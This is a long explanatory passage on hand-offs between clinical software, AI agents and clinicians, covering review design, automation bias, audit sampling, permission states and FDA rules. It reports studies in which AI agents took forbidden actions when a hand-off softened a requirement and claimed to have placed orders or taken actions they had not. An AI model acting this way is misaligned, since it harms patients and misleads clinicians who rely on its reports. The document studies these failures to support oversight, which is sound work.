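Someone has to receive an ambulance request, understand it and respond in time, whether a person confirms the request or only has the chance to cancel it. Authority can change at that moment, so a clinic should agree on how the hand-off will work before it connects the two sides.

### Writing the specification

A hand-off specification is a short document that covers a single hand-off. The people responsible for each side should write it together. They start with the decision the recipient has to make, list the information it requires, and mark what the sender can't supply. Next, they agree on who takes the case, by when, and what happens if that person doesn't respond. Finally, they work out how to undo anything the recipient might do by mistake.

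The example below is for the man with atrial fibrillation. At 2:10 a.m. his patch records a fast heartbeat, and the software alerts the on-call doctor. The times are illustrative, and each clinic's clinicians should set their own.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Content | Alert 4127: heart rate about 160 for 12 minutes, probably atrial fibrillation; the tracing; his list of medicines |
| Missing or uncertain | The software's confidence is 80%; the patch lost contact for 3 minutes; his symptoms are unknown, and so is whether he took last night's tablets |
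| What must not happen yet | Nobody may close the alert until a clinician has viewed the tracing and someone has spoken to him |
| Mode before and after | Automation up to the alert; augmentation afterwards, because the doctor decides what to do |
| Named recipient | Dr Mensah, on call until 8 a.m. |
| Deadline | 2:25 a.m. |
| Acknowledgement | Dr Mensah opens the tracing and accepts the case; a delivery receipt doesn't count |
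| If nobody replies | At 2:25 the alert goes to a nurse at the all-night service; at 2:30 the software rings the man, and if he doesn't answer, it requests an ambulance |
| Reversal | Dr Mensah or the nurse can cancel the ambulance; after a false alarm, the software corrects the record and tells the man |

At 2:10, the software should also ask the man about his symptoms. If he reports chest pain or has fainted, he needs an ambulance at once, regardless of the doctor's deadline.

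The clinic should prevent the software from sending an alert with a blank entry. "Unknown" is acceptable because Dr Mensah then knows what to find out, whereas she could take a blank to mean there is nothing to report.

### Lessons from human hand-offs

The best evidence on structured hand-offs comes from doctors changing shifts. I-PASS is a memory aid for what they should cover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) counted errors across 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals, for six months before and six months after I-PASS was introduced.

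Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Talking through each patient still took about two and a half minutes. The study had no control group, so other changes could have contributed. But the rate of unpreventable injuries stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the hospitals were treating healthier patients or overlooking more injuries.

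Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and medication errors, the most common kind, hardly changed overall. The doctors also attended a workshop, practised in simulations and got feedback from senior colleagues, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the memory aid alone.

Better hand-off documents don't guarantee better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic hand-offs. Eight of the nine elements they checked were still better after 18 months, but they found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions. Staff also tend to return to old habits, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls the most evident limitation of I-PASS. It cites a study in which an electronic form raised compliance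 from 73% to 96%.

A test result can also reach the right person and still not be acted on. Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans in the US Veterans Affairs system. Clinicians left 18% of the alerts unacknowledged. Timely follow-up was missing for 9.7% of unacknowledged alerts and 7.3% of acknowledged ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The odds of missed follow-up were about twice as high when an alert went to two clinicians instead of one, perhaps because each relied on the other. This is why the example names one doctor, brings in the nurse only after the deadline, and keeps the alert open until someone has spoken to the man.

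Much of this also applies to software. Compliance is easier because a program can fill in every entry each time. But the contingency plan matters more, because a doctor who gets no answer will usually try someone else, while software will do so only if someone has programmed it to.

Of the practices people use in hand-offs, repeating back carries over least well to software. When Dr Mensah summarises a case in her own words, a colleague can hear whether she has understood it. If a program returns the same text, that shows only that the text arrived. It would be more informative if the receiving software reported what it will do next and what would make it stop, so that a separate check could compare this with the original message. A colleague can also answer questions about things she never wrote down, whereas data that a component has discarded can't be queried later.

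### Hand-offs between AI agents

Laboratory tests of AI agents give some idea of which entries matter most. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, used simulated office tasks, such as sending out a document that still needed security approval. One agent identified the missing approval, a second wrote the hand-off and a third acted on it. The third agent never took a forbidden action when the hand-off stated the requirement directly, but took one in 60.8% of cases when the hand-off left the approval for someone else to sort out later. A hand-off could also mention the missing approval but describe it as a formality.

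Sun and colleagues repaired 64 hand-offs by adding four facts: that the agent must stop, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a separate comparison, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced the rate to zero, whereas adding only the unmet requirement left it at 73.4%. "Nobody has asked about symptoms" is therefore a weaker message than "do not close this alert until someone has spoken to the patient". The tasks weren't clinical, and the researchers chose conditions likely to weaken the requirement, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a hospital.

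Agents can also put too much trust in what they receive. In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 models medical exam questions and X-rays. When two other agents gave the same wrong answer to an exam question, the agent being tested adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, though it had answered differently alone. On one set of X-rays, a false flag from an automated "pre-screen" raised acceptance of a wrong reading from 40% to 70%. Agents adopted a wrong answer in 42% of cases when it was worded confidently and in 14% when it was hedged. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to state uncertainty in the hand-off message.

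*AgentAsk* (2025) classifies 824 errors at hand-offs in general multi-agent systems. Corrupted content accounted for 36.8%, missing information for 29.1% and unclear references for 27.3%. In the other 6.8%, the task didn't suit the agent that received it.

A structured record of the work so far reduces some of these problems. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested six models on 1,039 tasks that another agent had begun. Structured records helped every model find the relevant evidence and helped most continue the work. But the best model at finding evidence wasn't the best at continuing the work, so a clinic should test a receiving component on the job it will take over.

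The record should also show where each fact came from. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) combined system logs with a worker's own report for 13 half-finished tasks from a non-clinical simulation, recording each fact's source and marking conflicts. By their estimate, the combined report preserved more useful information than either source alone. It also contained much less misinformation than a report that an AI model wrote directly from the same material. They didn't test whether anyone resumed the work more successfully. Dr Mensah should be able to tell which facts came from the patch's log and which came from the man's own answers.

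A clinical test suggests how much a weak hand-off can reduce diagnostic accuracy. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, one agent ordered tests for patients with abdominal pain, a second interpreted the laboratory results and a third ranked possible diagnoses. The team of top-scoring components was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for one of the best other teams. The first team's diagnosing model had scored 78% on a separate set of similar cases when it did all three jobs, so relying on the other agents' work seems to have lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

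Many clinical studies can't detect this kind of loss. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) assumed that agents communicate without error, with no messages lost or shortened. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 studies. About 82% of these used several agents, but about 92% had no agent that starts work in response to an event, as Dr Mensah's alert would require.

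### Agents that act in health records

Some hand-offs end with an agent placing an order in the patient's record. An early benchmark, MedAgentBench, has 300 mostly short tasks, such as retrieving a result or ordering a test. At first, the best model completed about 70% of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. A second version gave the agent better tools and instructions, and GPT-4.1 reached 91%.

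Longer tasks are much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 tasks from real consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists. Each task takes an average of 27 steps in the record system, from finding old results to placing orders and writing a note. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt. Over three attempts, it completed about 57% at least once and 28% every time, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for nearly 30 tasks.

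About half of the failed checks involved clinical reasoning, usually because the agent left out a detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan. Roughly a fifth involved actions, where the agent typically wrote the correct action in the note but did not place the order. This mistake is particularly dangerous at a hand-off, because the next doctor or agent will read the note and assume the order exists. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) similarly found that some patient-facing agents claimed to have taken clinical actions they had not carried out.

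Companies have released stronger models since *PhysicianBench* appeared in May 2026, and these probably make fewer such mistakes. In that test, though, errors in taking actions made up a similar share of failures in strong and weak models, so a clinic should check for missing orders even if it uses a newer model.

An agent may also place different orders for the same patient when given the same task again. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs. On a setting that allows more random variation, one small model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and its orders varied between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and in 28 it changed a code, value or dose. On a less random setting, the clinical content of its orders never varied. The models were far weaker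 than the leading ones, but a hospital could run models of this kind on its own computers to keep patients' data private.

In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave all five runs a failing grade even though the agent's actions differed materially between runs. It also returned a success message for an order that the real record server would have rejected. A clinic should therefore run each test case several times and compare the orders as well as the scores. Once the agent is in use, separate software should confirm that an order is in the record before anyone receives a message saying so.

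Agents also hand cases over too rarely. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* tested 16 agent systems on health-record cases. The most accurate was right 76.1% of the time, and all 16 were too ready to give a definite answer when the record didn't have enough information to answer the question. A developer can make an agent more cautious, but someone then has to deal with the extra cases it hands over.

### How many cases one clinician can take

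Suppose Dr Mensah handles every escalation from the clinic's software and needs an average of 10 minutes per case. If 40 cases arrive in a 12-hour shift, they take up 400 of her 720 minutes. Cases sometimes queue even though she has 320 minutes to spare, because they arrive at random and some take longer than others.

The standard formula for a queue with one server gives the average wait before she starts on a case. Let *λ* be the number of cases that arrive per minute and *μ* the number she can finish per minute, here 0.1. The average wait is then

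*λ* / [*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)].

With 40 cases, *λ* is 40/720, or about 0.056, and the average wait is 12.5 minutes. With 60 cases, *λ* is about 0.083 and the average wait is 50 minutes. The wait is four times as long with only 50% more cases because she has much less spare time to catch up.

The average also does not show how often she misses a deadline. The chance that a case waits longer than *t* minutes is (*λ*/*μ*)e^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*). The last column below shows this chance for *t* = 15. The bottom row uses the corresponding formulas for two clinicians who share a queue.

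| Escalations per shift | Clinicians | Share of time busy | Average wait | Cases that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 17% | 2 minutes | 5% |
| 40 | 1 | 56% | 12.5 minutes | 29% |
| 60 | 1 | 83% | 50 minutes | 65% |
| 60 | 2 | 42% each | 2 minutes | 4% |

With 40 escalations per shift, Dr Mensah misses the 15-minute deadline in more than a quarter of cases, even though the average wait is shorter. If an update makes the software more cautious and it escalates 60 cases, she misses the deadline in most of them. The fallback then becomes routine, with many cases passing to the nurse and some of those to the ambulance service. To start on 95% of cases within 15 minutes, Dr Mensah could take only about 12 per shift.

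Putting urgent cases first shortens their wait. If 10 of the 60 cases are urgent and she always takes those next, they wait about 10 minutes on average, while the other 50 wait about 58 minutes. However, the order then depends on the component that labels cases as urgent, and an urgent patient it labels as non-urgent may wait for an hour.

The formula describes a queue that has been running for a long time. A shift that starts with no backlog would have a shorter average wait, especially with 60 cases. But real alarms can arrive in clusters, which makes waits longer, for example when a network fault disconnects many patches at once. A clinic can get a better estimate by replaying its own alarm times. The specification should include the number of escalations at which a second clinician joins, and the clinic should recalculate that number before anyone changes the software's threshold.

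### Finding failures in the logs

*Digital Information Ecosystems in Modern Care Coordination and Patient Care Pathways* (2024) describes how health-record systems log who opened or changed an entry and when. If every message about a case carries the same alert number, a clinic can match those logs with the software's logs and look for hand-offs that went wrong.

| Failure | How it might happen to the man's alert | Sign in the logs |
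|---|---|---|
| No owner | The alert goes to "cardiology on call" or to a doctor whose shift has ended | The recipient is a team or someone off duty, and no individual accepts the case |
| Duplicated action | The patch company's software and the clinic's software both request an ambulance | Two requests for one patient within minutes, perhaps under different alert numbers |
| Lost context | Dr Mensah sees the heart rate but not the warning that the patch lost contact | An entry is complete in the sender's copy and blank or shorter in the recipient's |
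| Silent timeout | The deadline passes and the nurse never gets the alert | A sending time, but no acknowledgement and no fallback step after the deadline |
| Repeated return to the sender | The clinic's system rejects the alert because it lacks his symptoms, and the patch software sends it again unchanged | The same alert number goes back and forth with no new information |

A silent timeout is the hardest of these to notice because the sign is a missing event. If the sending software has crashed, its timer has probably stopped too, so the timer should run on a separate system that raises an alarm when it finds neither an acknowledgement nor a fallback step.

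Duplicate requests become more likely as a hospital buys more agents. Prakash and colleagues warn that departments which introduce agents separately can end up with overlapping agents and unclear ownership. A shared alert number lets the ambulance service recognise a second request for the same event. When the numbers differ, the service can match requests by patient and time, but a person should check before cancelling one, because the patient may have got worse.

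To limit repeated returns, the clinic can let the recipient return a case once, with a stated reason, and then pass the case to a person. It shouldn't forbid returns entirely, because a recipient that can't return an incomplete case may act on it.

The clinic can trigger each of these failures with test alerts before real patients depend on the system. Dr Mensah could leave one alert unanswered to see whether the nurse receives it at the deadline. Staff could send another twice, delete an entry from a third, and address a fourth to a doctor on leave. They should repeat the tests after a software update or a change to the rota, since either could break a hand-off that used to work.

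Logs can also make a good hand-off look like a failure. If Dr Mensah sees the alert on her phone and rings the man straight away, the log may show no acknowledgement. Staff should ask her what happened before they count the case as a timeout. If clinicians often act without pressing the accept button, it is probably too slow to use in an emergency.

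## Checking that human review works after deployment

Hand-off logs record when a clinician accepted a case, but not whether she considered it first. So a hospital can classify a task as augmentation and have an approval on file for every patient, yet still leave nearly all the decisions to software.

### How augmentation becomes automation

Suppose software drafts 120 replies a day for one doctor, and reading each draft properly takes two minutes. Reading them all would take four hours, but she has one, so each draft gets 30 seconds. If the software is right 98% of the time, she sees 49 sound drafts for every faulty one. Most of her checking changes nothing, which gives her a reasonable motive to read faster. She has a further motive to approve drafts as they are if approving is quicker than editing. The software then has most of the effective authority, even though nobody decided to automate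 the task.

Hospitals easily underestimate the work of checking that human review functions after deployment. The clinicians Mache and colleagues interviewed thought meaningful control would depend on their organisations providing the right conditions. Published evaluations are of little help to those organisations. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis in which 83% of evaluations of agentic AI measured technical correctness and only 5% examined behaviour over time.

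Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into two types. A doctor makes an error of commission if she approves a recommended dose too high for a patient whose poor kidney results are on the same screen. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't order a needed test because the software didn't suggest it.

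### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

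Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the three flawed cases account for all of that difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so haste probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice, not whether AI helps overall. The advice with planted errors was also wrong in half the cases, which is far from normal use.

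*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

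In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to tell. It did seem to make the bias more severe, because participants under time pressure moved closer to the AI's wrong answers. The size of the effect depends on the task and on how users came to trust the software, so a hospital can't assume that a figure from one department applies to another.

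Explanations do not reliably protect clinicians from being misled by AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

### Physicians alone, physicians with AI, and AI alone

*AI Consilium* also summarises three randomized trials that bear on whether physicians and AI do better together. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, on patient care decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the third, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before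 or after forming their own, but the combination was again not clearly better than the AI alone.

A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, also cited there, found that clinicians do better on average with AI help than without it on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the benefit varied and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. AI usually improves a physician's performance, even though a physician with AI doesn't necessarily do better than the AI alone.

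In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatologists and trainees to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, which anyone can download. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

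| | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |

If these physicians are treated as reviewers, they corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors, or 34%, and gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, or 10%. At those rates, review corrects as many errors as it introduces when the AI is wrong about 24% of the time. This AI was wrong only 12.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. However, they had no information that the AI lacked, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient.

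The sources helped physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice more convincing. When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

Newer models seem likely to widen the gap between AI alone and physicians with AI. Chanda and colleagues tested GPT-5 alone on a larger set of dermatology questions, and it was right about 93% of the time. All the models in these trials are older than the best ones of late 2026. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for a reviewer to recognise.

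*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomized evidence comes from written cases. In real visits, too little reliance on the AI can be as important a problem as too much. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, for example, clinicians often failed to follow valid alerts.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs enough skill to recognise a mistake, and relying on AI may erode that skill. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of doctors at Polish centres that had begun using AI software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. Its main measure was the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into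 cancer).

In examinations without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced the software to 22.4% afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

This observational study compared earlier patients with later ones. The centres didn't randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Workload or the mix of patients may also have changed in ways that adjusting for age and sex couldn't correct. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres did randomize colonoscopies after introducing the software. That randomization doesn't make the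 earlier patients comparable with the later ones.

The study period was also short, from September 2021 to March 2022. Experienced doctors may not lose a skill within a few months, but they might look less carefully once they are used to a prompt. Reduced attention would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but just as harmful to a patient examined while the software is off.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the study as a sign that doctors can learn from the software over time. Many trials have also found that AI increases detection while it is running, as The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* notes. The Polish result is therefore a better reason to test what doctors can do without the software than to remove it. According to the US Agency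 for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), autopilots also led pilots at first to miss warnings, trust the automation too much and lose manual skill, and the aviation industry reduced these problems through research, redesign and training.

### Strengthening review or moving to audit

One response is to improve the review itself. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 96 Chinese physicians received ten written cases and advice from GPT-5.2. The physicians always recorded their own diagnosis first. In the control group, 59% of final diagnoses were correct. Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no difference (60%), but accuracy rose to 72% when an on-screen reminder of their responsibility appeared whenever they disagreed with the AI.

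Telling reviewers to be careful therefore seems less useful than directing their attention to the cases that need it. The experiment shows that the design of review matters, but it had only 24 physicians in each group, and its cases came from licensing examinations. No group left the decision to the AI alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether good review improves on the AI's decisions.

Where the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, the other response is to stop reviewing every case and put the effort into audit. Greater accuracy could be one criterion for the delegation that Jia and colleagues propose. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial that suggests where this might apply. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and in 12 readings a pathologist's adoption of an AI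 error met the strict definition of harm. With so few errors to catch, review may fall below its break-even point.

The American Medical Association maintains that humans must remain in the loop (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, take a narrower position (UVA Research News, 2026, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*). They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment, which involves a patient's circumstances and the acceptance of risk. Their argument applies to choosing a treatment, so it does not justify having a doctor recheck a scan that software reads better than she does.

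A hospital can get much of the evidence it needs from its own records. Review changes a result only when the reviewer overrides the AI, so independent experts can judge just those cases, without knowing which answer came from the AI. In the earlier example with a 4% error rate, the experts would judge only about 34 overrides per 1,000 cases. If the errors that reviewers correct do not outweigh the ones they introduce, taking the harm of each into account, the hospital should change the review or drop it.

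Hospitals would have to run a trial to find out whether a better form of review helps. They could randomly assign cases to AI with audit, ordinary review, or review in which the clinician records a view first and gets a prompt when the AI disagrees. Clinicians would need their normal access to patients, because what they learn at the bedside is their main advantage over the AI. The trial would need about 47,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 cases. Even then, a result from lung pathology might not apply to prescribing.

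### What to measure

Time per review is the easiest measure to collect. If a summary takes two minutes to read and the typical approval takes eight seconds, the clinic has automated the task. A longer time is weaker evidence that the doctor read the summary, since she may have left the screen open while answering the phone. It also helps to record whether she opened the original tracing or test result, and to compare review times at the start and end of a shift.

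The override rate alone does not show how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose reviewers override 1.1% of outputs. They may be attentive reviewers of software that is wrong in 0.2% of cases, correcting 60% of its errors and wrongly overturning 1% of its correct outputs. Passive reviewers would produce a similar rate if the software were wrong in 4% of cases and they corrected only 20% of its errors. The attentive reviewers would miss fewer than 1 software error per 1,000 cases, compared with 32 for the passive ones.

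Chanda and colleagues use two measures that avoid this confusion: how often a physician who is wrong adopts correct advice, and how often a physician who is right resists incorrect advice. In their study, both were about 64%. To calculate them, a hospital has to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer, which it could ask for in a small random sample of cases.

A hospital can directly measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding test cases, which are outputs with known mistakes, to the normal queue. Separate software blocks any that a reviewer approves from reaching a pharmacy or a patient. Staff should know that the programme exists, but not which cases are tests. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 inserted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. At five test cases a week, it takes ten weeks to collect 50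 results.

The inserted errors have to resemble real ones. A summary that leaves out an allergy, or a wrong answer with a source that seems to support it, is a much better test than an absurd dose. The hospital should also avoid inserting so many errors that reviewers become more alert than they would be at the software's real error rate.

For skills such as colonoscopy, hospitals could periodically test doctors on recorded examinations without AI, so that no patient misses the benefit of the software. If scores fell, the hospital would have a warning that its doctors were becoming less able to review the software's output and to take over if it failed.

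Outcomes such as missed diagnoses, readmissions and injuries are slow to appear and have many causes, but they can reveal mistakes that neither the software nor the reviewer caught. AHRQ recommends adding AI-specific categories to incident reports and comparing the tool's performance with the vendor's figures. Where possible, the hospital should also compare outcomes with those of similar patients whom clinicians manage without the AI. If it compares the software only with its own past performance, it can miss a fault that has been there since deployment.

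### How long an audit takes to find an error

Suppose software handles 1,000 cases a week by itself and makes one serious error per 1,000 cases. Auditors check a random 10%, the upper end of the range in the last stage of Utah's first prescribing pilot. Their 100 cases a week contain 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 serious errors on average, so the first error takes about 10 weeks to appear in the sample. By then the software has made about ten serious errors, about nine of them in cases the auditors did not check.

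Auditors take ten weeks on average to find a serious error, but there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that they will still have found none by then. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need about 30 weeks. If they recognise only 60% of the serious errors they examine, the average wait rises to nearly 17 weeks.

With a 10% random sample, the software makes about ten errors for each one sampled, whatever the error rate. If an update triples the error rate, the first sampled error appears after about three weeks instead of ten, but after the same number of errors. A task in which ten such errors would be unacceptable needs a larger sample, a check before the action, or a better way to choose cases.

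Targeted sampling can find errors sooner for the same amount of work. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 weekly cases have a warning sign, such as low confidence or an unplanned return visit, and these include 70% of the serious errors. If auditors check 90 of those cases and 10 of the others, they find the first error after about three weeks on average. The ten ordinary cases still matter because a new kind of error may have none of the known warning signs. After a serious error, auditors should search past cases for the same fault rather than wait for the next one to appear in the sample.

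### When to reduce the AI's authority

Finding an error protects later patients only if somebody can act on it. A hospital can withhold a single action, reduce a component's authority or suspend the component entirely. Liu and Liu propose four permission states in their November 2026 viewpoint, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*. In delegated and restricted execution, the AI acts by itself within wider or narrower limits, so both are automation. The recommendation-only state is augmentation, and under human control the AI has no authority to decide or act.

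One example of why human review needs checking after deployment is a patient on warfarin who is travelling when a blood test is due. An AI agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was good and closes the task. Each step may be acceptable, but together they can leave nobody responsible for making sure the test takes place.

In the proposal, a separate system tracks the missing test. If the deadline is close and nobody has confirmed an appointment, that system automatically blocks the agent from postponing the test again or changing the dose. The agent may still contact the patient and make recommendations, and the patient is not told to stop the drug. An alert alone wouldn't be enough, because the agent could keep acting until somebody read it.

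The table applies this approach more widely. Its threshold for inserted errors is an example, and no trial has yet tested whether Liu and Liu's proposal makes patients safer.

| Trigger | Response | Who can act at once |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's data are missing, old or contradictory | Withhold the action and escalate the case | Separate software, or any clinician treating the patient |
| More cases need review than clinicians can handle in time | Limit what the AI may do, or add a clinician; don't switch off safety alerts | The clinician in charge of the shift |
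| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the inserted errors | Hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a view, and cut the number of cases per reviewer | The department's clinical lead |
| The vendor changes the model, or the hospital uses it for new patients | Require case-specific approval until the new tests are complete | The component's named owner |
| A serious error could be affecting other patients | Suspend that action for everyone and reassess patients already affected | The senior clinician on duty or the hospital's safety lead |

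Suspension, the last response, shouldn't wait for proof that the AI caused the harm. Liu and Liu would allow it for a persistent or serious pattern while the investigation continues. For the same reason, the people named in the table need a way to suspend the AI that works at night and doesn't require the vendor's agreement. The AI agent must not be able to change its own permissions or the thresholds that limit them. Patients should also be able to refuse a type of automated action through a route that doesn't depend on the agent.

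Moving a faulty component from automation to augmentation is safe only if reviewers can catch its errors. If they catch only 20% of the errors in inserted cases, an approval step would let about four out of five errors through, and suspension is the better choice. But suspension also gives clinicians more work. If the software handles 1,000 cases a week and each would take a clinician ten minutes, the hospital has about 167 extra hours of work a week. It should decide in advance which patients come first and who will do the work, and check that those people have kept the necessary skills.

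Restoring authority should be harder than removing it. Liu and Liu require a person to renew it explicitly, for a defined task and period, with evidence that the conditions for safe use have returned. A week in which an audit finds no serious errors isn't enough evidence, because at one serious error per 1,000 cases, a 10% audit would find none in about nine weeks out of ten, even if nobody had fixed anything.

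## Regulation, licensing and liability for each mode

A hospital can give an AI component only as much authority as the law allows. In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what it analyses, who receives the result and how soon that person must act. A change in any of these can turn exempt software into a medical device, even if the code stays the same.

### The US exemption for decision support

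The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exemption. The current text dates from 29 January and makes a minor correction to a version issued on 6 January. Software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
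2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The exemption covers some augmentation but no automated treatment decisions. Software in monitoring mode is hard to classify because the criteria concern recommendations about a patient's care. A monthly report on a doctor's past prescribing contains no such recommendation and may not be a device.

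The FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what information is missing for the patient at hand. One of the agency's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but it is still a device because the doctor can't tell which information it used or what most influenced its suggestions. Vendors of tools built on large language models may struggle to meet this criterion, since they often can't fully explain why the tool gave a particular answer.

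A tool qualifies for the FDA exemption based on what the vendor intends the professional to be able to do, so it can qualify even if doctors approve its suggestions within seconds. The FDA does take automation bias into account, and it excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. But the exemption doesn't depend on workload, so a tool can still qualify when a doctor has 120 drafts to approve in an hour and no time to review the reasoning behind them.

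The third criterion also rules out software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That is sensible, because the software would otherwise have to add inappropriate options just to produce a list. Still, a single suggestion steers a doctor more than a list does, so hospitals shouldn't treat the FDA's leniency as evidence that the two designs are equally safe.

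The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the January revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

### How a hand-off changes the legal class

The table applies the guidance to software that might help the man with atrial fibrillation.

| What the software does | Recipient | Likely position |
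|---|---|---|
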